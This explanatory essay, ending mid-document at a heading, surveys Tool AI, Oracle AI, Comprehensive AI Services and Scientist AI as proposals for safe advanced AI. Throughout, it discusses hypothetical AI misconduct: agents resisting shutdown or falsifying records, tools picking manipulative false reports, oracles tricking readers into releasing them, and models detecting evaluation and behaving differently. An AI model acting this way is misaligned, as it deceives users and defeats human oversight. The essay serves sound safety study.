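# Microscope AI and its predecessors: Tool AI, Oracle AI and Comprehensive AI Services

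## What is Tool AI, and why did Yudkowsky doubt that it would be safe?

Tool AI, Oracle AI, Comprehensive AI Services and Microscope AI are proposals, dating from 2012 to 2019, for getting the benefits of very capable artificial intelligence without building a machine that pursues goals in the world. They were responses to a shared worry about agents, which are systems that choose actions for their expected effect on the world and carry them out. To do that, an agent needs a world-model, the part of a system that represents how things are and predicts what would follow from what. It also needs a way to rank the futures it predicts. In theory this is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as it can.

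Nobody knows how to write a utility function that covers everything people care about. This hardly matters with a weak agent, because people notice the mistake and correct it. But a very capable agent whose utility function counts only the length of a hospital's waiting list could shorten the list by turning patients away or falsifying the records. It would also have a reason to stop the staff from switching it off, because it couldn't shorten the list once it was off. The more capable the agent, the more options like these it has, and past some point people may be unable to intervene. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the best-known researcher at the Singularity Institute, a research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute concluded that the first agent this capable must have a "Friendly" utility function, one reasonably in harmony with what humans want.

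The four proposals are alternatives to building an AI agent. Tool AI, which Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2012, works out which action scores best and displays the result, leaving the action to people. Oracle AI, which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed in a paper the same year, affects the world only by answering questions. In Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, from 2019, general intelligence is a property of many task-focused systems rather than of one agent. Microscope AI, an idea of Chris Olah's that was also published in 2019, means training a model to predict data and then learning from its internals instead of using its outputs.

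### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and donors kept asking him about the Singularity Institute. *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), published on 11 May, explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. He doubted that anyone could build a Friendly agent safely. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail without feedback and this one would allow no trial run. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He also complained that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

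Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting to get another. A utility function could be fitted to this behaviour, as to any behaviour, but the program does not act to maximize any single quantity, and deceiving the user would serve no purpose. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way or could easily do so. IBM's quiz program Watson spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have listed its candidate answers with a score for each.

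Karnofsky then described the difference as two sets of instructions that begin the same way. Both calculate which action A would maximise a parameter P, given a fixed data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, its intermediate outcomes, and which other actions score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could keep the calculation separate from what follows it, partly because existing software does so. He also had an intuition, in which he was "not highly confident", that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them before executing any. If the code keeps those operations separate, a programmer can leave the execution out. The remaining program contains no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he called it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something.

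He also distinguished his proposal from Oracle AI in this way. The oracles he had read about were either agents with a utility function, kept in a box under human guard, or agents carefully designed to want to answer helpfully. A tool would have no motivation that its designers needed to contain or get right. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to manipulate people by choosing what to tell them for its effect rather than its truth.

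Some people objected to Karnofsky's proposal because they expected general intelligence to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and expected such a program to become an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and the result could still be a tool, and that software able to improve itself would probably already be very useful as a tool. Others objected that scoring options takes data and that gathering data is an action. He answered that the tool treats its existing data as fixed and can print suggestions for what else to collect. People could relax their review of those suggestions field by field, as they saw the process work.

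The remaining objection was that someone would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky replied that a programmer that reckless would not use Friendliness theory either, so the remedy was security against such launches. This reply weakens the case for the Institute's research programme, but it does little to support tool AI, since Karnofsky concedes that people may not choose tools. Gwern Branwen later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools on both price and ability.

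### The program, line by line

A year before the essay, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute's work, had debated the idea by telephone and then by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). Tallinn kept asking what would make it safe. Karnofsky answered with short pseudocode for what he called a "Google Maps AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as able as people in all areas.

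- `construct_utility_function(process_user_input())` turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky assumed it would understand a speaker about as well as a person does.
- `foreach $action in $all_possible_actions` starts a loop over a fixed list of everything one might do.
- `prediction_function($action,$data)` is the world-model. It takes one action and the stored data and returns the expected outcome.
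- `utility_function($action_outcome)` gives that outcome its score.
- `if ($utility > $leading_utility)` compares the score with the best so far and, if it is higher, stores the new score and the new action as the leaders.
- `report($leading_action)` displays the winner. It breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

The program finds the action *a* with the highest value of *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)), where *f* predicts the action's outcome from the data *D* and *U* scores that outcome. Replacing `report` with `execute` would turn the program into an agent.

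Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn picked the predictor. Karnofsky imagined it predicting the way humans do, but with better hardware and more data. Tallinn thought that a predictor good enough to be called AGI would need nearly all the abilities in question, so the function had become a "rug" hiding all the potential problems. He also pointed out that someone could undo the design with a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for packets to send to the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably feasible, but he was more afraid of a person using the tool to take over the world. He thought the tool would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from others.

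Tallinn and Karnofsky did not reach agreement. Tallinn put the probability of the full scenario, in which the first AGI is such a tool, has no side effects, and is never used to build another kind of AI, at less than 10 percent and probably less than 1 percent. Karnofsky thought something close to it was very likely. Neither had evidence beyond the history of ordinary software, and Karnofsky attributed their disagreement to intuitions about how people would behave.

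### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky first replied in a brief comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He argued that getting the mathematics right for a tool is not much easier than for an agent, even if the word "tool" sounds safer. He did not mean to "completely deny" that tools might be safer than agents. In his full reply in June 2012, he went through the pseudocode looking for the parts that nobody knew how to write. He found four and called them "magical", meaning only that no one had yet explained how they work.

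The program has to infer what the user wants. For a single request, this is much the same problem as the one in Friendliness theory. The program also needs a world-model good enough to predict the consequences of any plan. It builds that model itself, and the model will include the user, so whoever programs the display has to find the part that represents the user.

Yudkowsky examined the planner most closely. No computer can check every possible action, and even a route-finder uses shortcuts to reach a good path without checking them all. For harder problems, finding the shortcuts takes research. Yudkowsky gave the example of Rubik's Cube, where by his account it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A planner that beats humanity at such problems must invent algorithms and write its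 own code, not just score routes. The plan it finds will depend on which plans its shortcuts happen to reach, as well as on the user's goal.

A tool AI's reasons for recommending a plan can be hard to explain. When Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommended a pawn move, its reasons were a search tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. After taking a dozen such answers on trust, the designers will naturally want to require that plans be understandable. The program then has to predict what a user will believe after reading a report, and select reports on that basis.

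### A worked example: the heating bill

An example with invented numbers shows why the basis of selection matters. A household spends 1,200 a year on heating and asks the tool how to cut the bill. One possible report is that insulating the loft would cost 500 and save 300 a year, which is true. Another is that the boiler is unsafe, which is false, but a user who believes it stops heating the house and saves 900 a year. Accuracy can be measured on three facts: whether the boiler is safe, what insulation costs and what it saves.

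| | True report: insulate | False report: unsafe boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly bill afterwards | 900 | 300 |
| Net saving over five years | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Facts the user has right | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If the program scores reports by the resulting bill, the lie scores higher than the true report over any period. The program chooses the lie without malice, because it compares the two reports only by their effect on the bill. It would choose the true report if it scored reports by the accuracy of the user's beliefs instead.

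Accuracy does not fully solve the problem, though. Suppose a third report predicts that the household will give up heating this winter, and the user despairs on reading it and does so. The report has made its own prediction come true, and the user's beliefs are correct. Yudkowsky made the same point with a grimmer medical case from a commenter. He added that scoring reports by the user's happiness would favour whatever makes the user happy, including drugs.

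Karnofsky's pseudocode, however, loops over actions rather than reports. "Turn the heating off" ranks first because it costs nothing and saves 900. An honest display then shows that this action saves 900 but leaves the house freezing. The user rejects it and adds the condition that the rooms stay at 19 degrees, and the next run recommends the insulation. Katja Grace made the general point in *Superintelligence 16* (2014), her notes for an online reading group. Persuasive wording can improve a tool's score if the tool searches for words to say to the user, but not if it searches for a plan, because a plan that sounds too awful to follow still keeps its high score. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* likewise took a tool to be a system that separates finding the answer from presenting it.

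The pseudocode is too vague to show whether it stays on the safe side of that line. As a commenter noted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, `prediction_function` could estimate what happens if people carry out an action, or what happens if the computer prints it. Under the second reading, the user's reaction affects the score, so the false boiler report could again score highest.

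### What the reply settles

Stuart Armstrong drew the strongest conclusion from this argument in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He argued that the best plan for a large goal will be something like a long series of emails, grants and commands, which nobody can judge without a summary. The summary is therefore "nearly the entirety of the problem", and a bad rule for writing summaries is as dangerous as a bad utility function. People cannot fix the rule by comparing summaries, because they do not know what the summaries leave out. Commenters replied that Armstrong had assumed an opaque machine, while Karnofsky plainly had in mind one whose reasoning people could read.

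Yudkowsky made the same assumption, and he and Karnofsky argued about it in the comments on the reply. Karnofsky said that good interfaces had repeatedly made complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and he said it would be hard to explain why it made any particular prediction. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good tools for doing that, and the exchange ended there.

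The reply does show that "display, don't execute" is not yet a design, because it leaves four hard components unspecified. An agent would need most of the same components, so Yudkowsky claimed that tools and agents require much the same safety work. He allowed that giving up self-modification would remove one part of that work. He also weakened the argument from existing software by pointing out that computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without asking permission. Programs that advise people are just the ones people notice.

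Yudkowsky did not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent, and had said he did not mean to. A person who can decline a plan does protect against bad plans that look bad. He also did not show that a planner with a separate display must drift into manipulation. One commenter objected that Karnofsky had pointed to a vast range of possible tools and Yudkowsky had condemned only a small part of it. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that does no original computer science. The objection is sound, but it applies only to modest tools. Karnofsky had also hoped for a tool that could cure every disease and do the Institute's own research better than the Institute, and Yudkowsky's reply is about tools that powerful.

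### Bostrom, and Karnofsky's second thoughts

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a tool as a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour, and doubts that leaving goals out of the design prevents such behaviour. Ordinary programs are safe because programmers work out the method themselves. A very capable program would be given only a test for success and would search for the method itself, and it might find a solution that passes the test in a way nobody intended. The search can also be dangerous before it finds a solution, because a sophisticated search has to plan its own work, and acquiring more computers and removing anyone who might interrupt it would help it finish. Bostrom suggests that a system explicitly built as an agent could be more predictable, because its goals would be visible.

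Grace questioned the premise that a powerful tool must be a search for whatever passes a test. A program could take a user's plan and describe its main consequences, choosing its output for how accurately it describes them and not for any effect the output would have. Later evidence is mixed. Branwen had thought the danger of agents arising inside tools was mostly theoretical until he saw GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, play the part of agents after being trained only to predict text. GPT-3 was imitating agents on request, which is far from a search that seizes computers, but nobody had built it to have goals.

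In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents was a likely reason AI experts ignored the Institute. After getting to know AI researchers better, he concluded that no established field, academic or otherwise, could be considered the home of expertise on these risks. Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the technical reasons his view of tools changed. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Deep learning made the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to get. He still saw some potential in tools but thought there was a greater risk that they would prove infeasible. He had become less confident that people could see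 how a program reached its answer, a question he and Yudkowsky had left open in 2012. Microscope AI would later start from that problem.

### The term since 2025

The term "Tool AI" has since returned with a different meaning. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, last revised in March 2025) calls on governments and companies to build tools instead of AGI. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and a tool as a powerful system that lacks the full combination. The essay's website would allow passive oracles that are both smart and general, narrow systems, and general systems at human level but no higher. It does not promise that these tools are harmless, and compares them with AGI as "a chainsaw, versus a pet tiger".

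Karnofsky's and Aguirre's definitions classify some machines differently. A self-driving car acts on its own, so Karnofsky would class it as an agent, but Aguirre would permit it because it is narrow. Karnofsky's tool was itself an AGI, and he thought it "our default picture" of how AGI would work. Aguirre offers tools as the alternative to AGI and expects companies to build dangerous AI unless someone stops them, so his safeguards are mostly legal and political. On a Future of Life Institute podcast about his essay series *A Better Path for AI*, he argued for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, backed by liability, limits on access and international cooperation.

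## Is an AI that only answers questions safe?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined this question in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Making an unrestricted superhuman AI safe had proved harder than expected, so they considered the oracle as a restricted alternative. They assumed an AI of at least human ability on an isolated computer that people can switch off and reset. People supply its information and read its answers over a single text channel. Karnofsky objected that such an oracle is still an agent, even though it is confined.

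Their key question was whether an oracle could be safe when the same AI would be unsafe without restrictions. The restrictions add nothing if the AI would be safe anyway, and they don't help if it can achieve its goals through its answers alone. The proposal is therefore useful only for systems between these two cases, and nobody knows how many of those there are. The three authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

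### True answers that help nobody

An oracle's answers can be true but useless. If a city asks how to reduce road deaths, "make fewer crashes fatal" is true but too vague to act on. A forecast of every vehicle's position for the next year might also be true, but it would contain too much detail for anyone to use. A good answer includes only the small part of the truth that the asker needs, which depends on what they already know.

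A good answer also depends on what people find acceptable. Closing every road would prevent road deaths, and to rule that answer out, the oracle has to understand human concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as a tolerable inconvenience. Yudkowsky made much the same point about tools. Scoring the answers is also difficult, because people who reward the answers they find informative may end up favoring confident, simple wording over a correct answer that is hard to believe.

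### Limiting the oracle and shaping its goals

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered ways to limit what an oracle can do, such as cutting it off from networks, and ways to shape its goals. Even a perfectly isolated oracle can affect the world through the people who read its answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that a capable oracle might trick or bribe its readers, or give advice whose side effects lead to its release. It also mentions informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and tried to talk another into letting it out, with surprising success. Role-play between humans can't establish how often a real oracle would escape, but it suggests that a text channel may be enough for one to persuade someone to release it.

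An oracle could be given the obvious goal of being correct. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* summarises Yudkowsky's argument against relying on this goal, which resembles Bostrom's warning that an AI may acquire more computers to finish a search. An oracle must also search for the few correct beliefs among the many possible ones, so it might turn everything outside its box into computing hardware, killing everyone. The argument skips a step, because a system can search for correct beliefs without seizing hardware. A chess program searches hard for the best move but never tries to obtain a faster processor, because its search covers only moves on the board. But an oracle whose search covers its own effects on the world could find a plan to seize hardware, or could make a forecast correct by causing the event it predicted.

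An oracle's limits and goals can support each other. The limits reduce the damage if its goals are wrong, and goals that give it little reason to escape make it less likely to try to get past the limits.

### Checking the answers

People can also test an oracle by checking a sample of its answers. Suppose they check 1,000 answers picked at random and find no errors. If the oracle's true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000. That is about 1 in 23,000 if *p* is 1 percent, but 37 percent if *p* is 0.1 percent, so a clean sample can't rule out a rate that low. The chance drops to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.3 percent. People can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below roughly 0.3 percent, which still allows about 300 wrong answers in the next 100,000.

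The calculation holds only if the oracle cannot tell which answers people will check. An oracle that could tell might answer those correctly and mislead people on the rest, and checking the sample would not reveal this. The sample also has to come from the questions whose answers people will rely on, because a thousand correct forecasts for next month are weak evidence that forecasts for the next fifty years will be correct.

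Recent evidence counts against the assumption. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Researchers at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, masked the internal activity of several language models at one sentence of a text, or added noise to it. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods use the same kind of masking, so the researchers discuss whether a model could learn to recognise training from its own internal activity.

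Sampling is unnecessary when people can check every answer, so the 2012 paper favours questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper containing its proof impossible to read without AI help.

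The proof also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician who wants to know whether the conjecture is true only has to trust the checker and confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture, without following the argument or trusting the AI that wrote it. The method works even for very long proofs. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean code for the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove in November, runs to 17.4 million lines.

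Most questions outside mathematics have no equivalent of Lean, and even in OpenAI's release, only some of the results came with a Lean certificate. No program can confirm that a trade policy will reduce poverty over thirty years, and by the time the outcome is known, the country has already adopted the policy. A program also can't confirm that a plan has no harmful side effects that nobody thought to look for. Questions about what people ought to value have no agreed test. When many answers would pass a test, the oracle still chooses which one people see.

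### Oracles with nothing to gain from manipulation

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to design oracles that would be safe even under very pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it gets its highest possible reward by escaping, and that at least one answer it could give would lead to its escape.

Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After each question, a random event with a small probability decides whether to hide the answer. Usually the answer stays visible, and the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads it. When the event, which they call an erasure, does occur, an automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer. The reward is

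*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a score that is highest on average when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. Minus the squared error is one such score. An answer that talks its readers into something earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward in any case where there are readers. Its best policy is to forecast what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

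Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was published, the company made 70 percent of what it would have made otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 without a published forecast, the network learns to predict 6, but publishing that prediction raises the company's profit to 7.8. In training, the error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

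That remaining error results from removing the incentive. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would do best by forecasting 10.5, because 70 percent of 6 plus 60 percent of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but only because it had raised the company's profit by 75 percent. The counterfactual oracle is off by 1.8 but has no incentive to influence profits. Its answer is also more useful for some purposes. For example, a government can use a forecast of flood deaths in a world without the forecast to learn what will happen if it does nothing.

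The design has other drawbacks. People can ask only about things that an automatic system can measure, and that system must resist manipulation. To learn whether a medical treatment works, they would have to run the trial whenever an erasure occurred, without seeing the oracle's answer. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

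The low-bandwidth oracle excludes dangerous answers by choosing only from a short list that people have judged safe, such as yes and no, or the names of ten companies. People read its choice, act on it and then reward the oracle. If they ask which of ten shares will do best next week, the reward could range from 1 for the best performer to 0 for the worst, with 7/9 for the third best. Because people do the scoring, this oracle can handle vaguer questions than the counterfactual one. To find out which research project is most promising, they could fund its choice and another picked at random, then reward it by how much better its choice turned out.

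Short answers carry little information, though, and combining them is risky. If people trust only 5-bit messages, which allow 32 answers, a question with 1,024 possible answers needs two messages. Two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, but this works only if each half can be judged on its own. A single oracle answering a series of questions raises a similar problem, so its reward must depend only on the current answer. And because people always read the answer, it can still be self-fulfilling. For example, a prediction that a share will rise may lead investors to buy it, which pushes up the price.

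Finding questions that fit these conditions takes work, and Armstrong later ran a contest offering $1,000 for good ones. Both designs also assume that the oracle's goal is the reward its designers wrote down, but training a neural network doesn't guarantee this.

### Scientist AI

In a 2025 paper on the dangers of building AI agents, Bengio and twelve colleagues proposed Scientist AI, an oracle trained to have no goals that would need containing. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compared it to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. The system would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given other statements, and would have no memory between questions.

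The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes two main changes to ordinary training. Current language models learn to imitate text, which may include imitating the drives of the people who wrote it. Scientist AI would first convert its text into records of who said what. For example, an advertisement claiming that a supplement cures colds would become a record that a seller made this claim. The system then has to explain why the seller made it, which could be because the supplement works or because the seller wants money. When someone later asks whether the supplement works, the system should give a probability based on all the evidence instead of imitating the advertisement.

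The other change is that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers must not choose between versions based on what happened after people used them. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on oracles, including the 2012 paper, which was about containing an existing superintelligence. They aim to keep preferences from forming. This partly answers Yudkowsky's argument, because acquiring hardware earns no reward when the search for correct beliefs runs over fixed data.

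Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would lead to serious harm even with a filter on its answers. The chance is at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with about the same training error, before training favours any of them, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. With invented figures, if one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The safety case depends on both numbers being small, which the paper supports with arguments instead of measurements. Dangerous predictors should be rare because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and training that ignores consequences should not tend to find them.

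The bound doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for converting text into records of claims, but not a finished method for doing it. They also concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and no question would reveal them. People using Microscope AI would look for such beliefs inside the network.

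Self-fulfilling forecasts also remain possible. The predictor can estimate what would happen if each forecast were published. If several would come true, separate code chooses between them using rules that people can inspect. The neural network therefore doesn't make the choice, but someone still has to write good rules.

As of late 2026, Scientist AI is mostly theory. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the safety case, proposes experiments to test its assumptions. In July, LawZero had roughly 40 staff and had not settled on a product, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Since then, NVIDIA has donated computing resources, and Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November, says LawZero plans to demonstrate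 its first working products in 2027. LawZero first wants to use Scientist AI to estimate whether an action proposed by another company's AI agent would cause harm, and to block the action if the risk is too high.

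## Can many AI services replace one general agent?

Tool AI and Oracle AI both start from a single, very capable machine and restrict what it can do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report written at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needs to build such a machine. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that a growing collection of AI services could do everything people want from AGI. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, explained that a service performs a particular task within fixed limits on its time, resources and the scope of its results. In Drexler's example, a superhuman translator might know a great deal of history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate a text and then stop.

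### From research tasks to general intelligence

Drexler's argument starts with how people make AI systems now. Researchers pick a problem, choose a range of possible designs, write an objective that scores them, and run a training method to find a good design. This work consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them requires a machine that can do everything.

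If AI can eventually automate and speed up every human task, that includes AI research. By 2017, programs were already searching for better neural network designs within limits that people had set. Better tools speed up research, which produces better tools, so progress can accelerate well before the automation is complete. Drexler describes this feedback as happening across the whole field of research, whereas other writers had imagined it inside one machine that keeps improving itself.

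Drexler equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. When no service exists for a task, a service that builds services can make one, either by training a new system or by combining existing services. Drexler says "comprehensive" where others say "general" because the collection can in this way come to perform any task, even though no single service can perform them all.

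No system in this account has to modify itself. A system that builds a better translator creates a separate product, which people can test before releasing it. The systems that build services upgrade one another. Drexler also thinks learning in one place is more efficient. If 1,000 self-driving cars each learned only from their own trips, each would take years to meet rare hazards. A developer who pools their records gathers experience 1,000 times as fast as a single car would and can copy the improved software to every car.

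### Why services need not add up to one agent

Many people had assumed that a group of very capable AI systems would behave like one large agent. Part of the reason is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anything whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function. Drexler accepts that a single service may meet these conditions, but they are so weak that even a program that does nothing meets them. A translator's utility function might cover only the quality of the current translation, which would give it no reason to acquire power.

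Systems that each meet the conditions may not meet them as a group. Suppose two services share a computing cluster. If both hold back, each scores 3. If only one takes extra capacity, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. If both take extra, each scores 2. Taking extra gives a service a higher score whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. A single agent whose utility rose with both scores would never choose that result.

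Drexler wants to use conflicts between services, for example by having one service look for faults in another's proposals. People can also consult two rival services separately, which they can't do with a single agent. He shows that a system of services need not be an agent, but some would be. He warns that people could assemble an agent from services, or that one could emerge by accident.

### Designing a drug

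Drexler tested his model on medical research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient, and pointed out that this goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people for experiments.

Drexler would instead divide the work among services. In a cancer drug project under his model, a search service might read the literature and suggest a protein to target. A design service would generate candidate molecules, simulate them and keep the best. A separate critic would be scored on finding faults, such as toxic effects. A testing service would plan laboratory experiments and send the results back to the designer. Another model, trained on written records to predict what people approve of, would flag steps they might object to. People would still decide on funding, experiments on living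 subjects and clinical use, as laws and institutional rules often require. No service would have the goal of curing cancer, and developers would select against services that used computing power on anything outside their task.

The project might also need a service that advises people on which molecule to develop. Suppose a molecule is worth 100 if people adopt it, and there is a 40 percent chance that they will. An adviser scored on the expected result would get 40, but could get 90 by exaggerating until the chance of adoption reached 90 percent. Drexler would instead score the adviser on the result assuming people follow the advice. Exaggerating would then make no difference, because the score would be 100 either way. He adds that competition between developers may still favour advice that people find appealing over advice that is good for them.

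Someone still has to plan the project as a whole. In the comments on Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked what would stop a planning service, even one with limited time and resources, from returning a plan to cure cancer that causes human extinction. Shah answered that the danger would then lie in the plan rather than in the aims of the system that wrote it. He thought this would be easier to address, but couldn't really say why. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler wanted people to break such a broad goal into narrower tasks before giving it to software. That helps only if people can divide the goal well, and Armstrong had already argued, in criticizing Tool AI, that nobody can judge a very long plan without a summary.

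### The forecast, the recommendation and the risks

Drexler predicts that AI will keep developing as a growing set of services. He recommends that developers keep to this pattern because people can test stable, separate parts and check them against each other. He considers it fortunate that his prediction and recommendation agree, since developers adopt safety measures more readily when these don't slow them down. The recommendation could still be sound if the prediction failed because single agents turned out to be cheaper or more capable. Services might still be safer, but developers would have to accept higher costs or less capability to use them.

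Drexler acknowledges that AI services carry risks. A collection of services that can build any AI system can also build a dangerous agent, and he thinks someone probably will build AGI unless others act to prevent it. Services could help people who intend harm, and even well-meant uses could disrupt employment, privacy and military security. Companies could use services to make products that please people but harm them, as addictive games do. Services that work closely together might also start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

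Drexler hopes that advanced services will arrive before powerful agents, which would give people time to build defences using those services. Dai doubted they would have this time, because someone could connect a planning service to one that carries out its plans. Shah replied that this wouldn't be the kind of agent Drexler meant, since people could still inspect its plans. But Shah agreed that the timing was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

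### Would single agents win?

Richard Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. Ngo's example was writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. A trained system might divide the work internally, but people might not understand the division, and Drexler's safety case depends on each service having a known task.

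Ngo also expected a service that directs the others to need broad knowledge and long plans, which would make it much like the agents Drexler wanted to avoid. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, a company has little reason to keep the executive. The company might then give the whole system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI.

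Shah based his objection on the history of deep learning. In computer vision and language, single networks trained on a whole task had beaten systems that people assembled from parts. He expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, and single agents to overtake them later. Drexler replied by email that single agents only seem more efficient because of an "illusion of simplicity". An agent that designs drugs still has to search, design, criticise and test, and putting these steps inside one opaque system doesn't remove them. That is true, but training might find a good way to divide the work, and developers would then not have to design the division themselves but would be much less able to inspect it.

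Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. The first is speed. If a trade takes one second of computing and one second of human checking, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading. If the software becomes 100 times faster, a trade takes 1.01 seconds with the check and 0.01 without it, so a firm that drops the check is 101 times as fast. The faster the software, the more a firm gains by removing the person. Removing the person can also improve accuracy. In chess, people once improved on their programs by choosing among suggested moves, but by about 2007 their own mistakes were increasingly losing them games.

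Drexler accepts that machines will take over fast decisions, such as those in trading and missile defence. He expects people to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. The United States, for example, spent decades planning a nuclear strategy that allows an immediate response. This is a good answer for a few large decisions, but a weaker one for the thousands of small decisions in, say, a software project, where no single choice seems worth a person's time.

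Branwen's second reason is that a system learns and computes better when it can choose its actions. Suppose it has to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it tests doses at random, it needs roughly 1,000 results to locate the threshold to within a thousandth. If it always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, it needs only 10, because each result halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. A system can also choose which parts of a problem should get more computation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning from human games and became superhuman by playing against itself.

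Shah answered that separate services could make these choices, so the collection would benefit without containing a general agent. AlphaGo is partial evidence for this, since its choices stayed within a board game. But Shah agreed with Branwen overall, because he expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

### How the forecasts have fared

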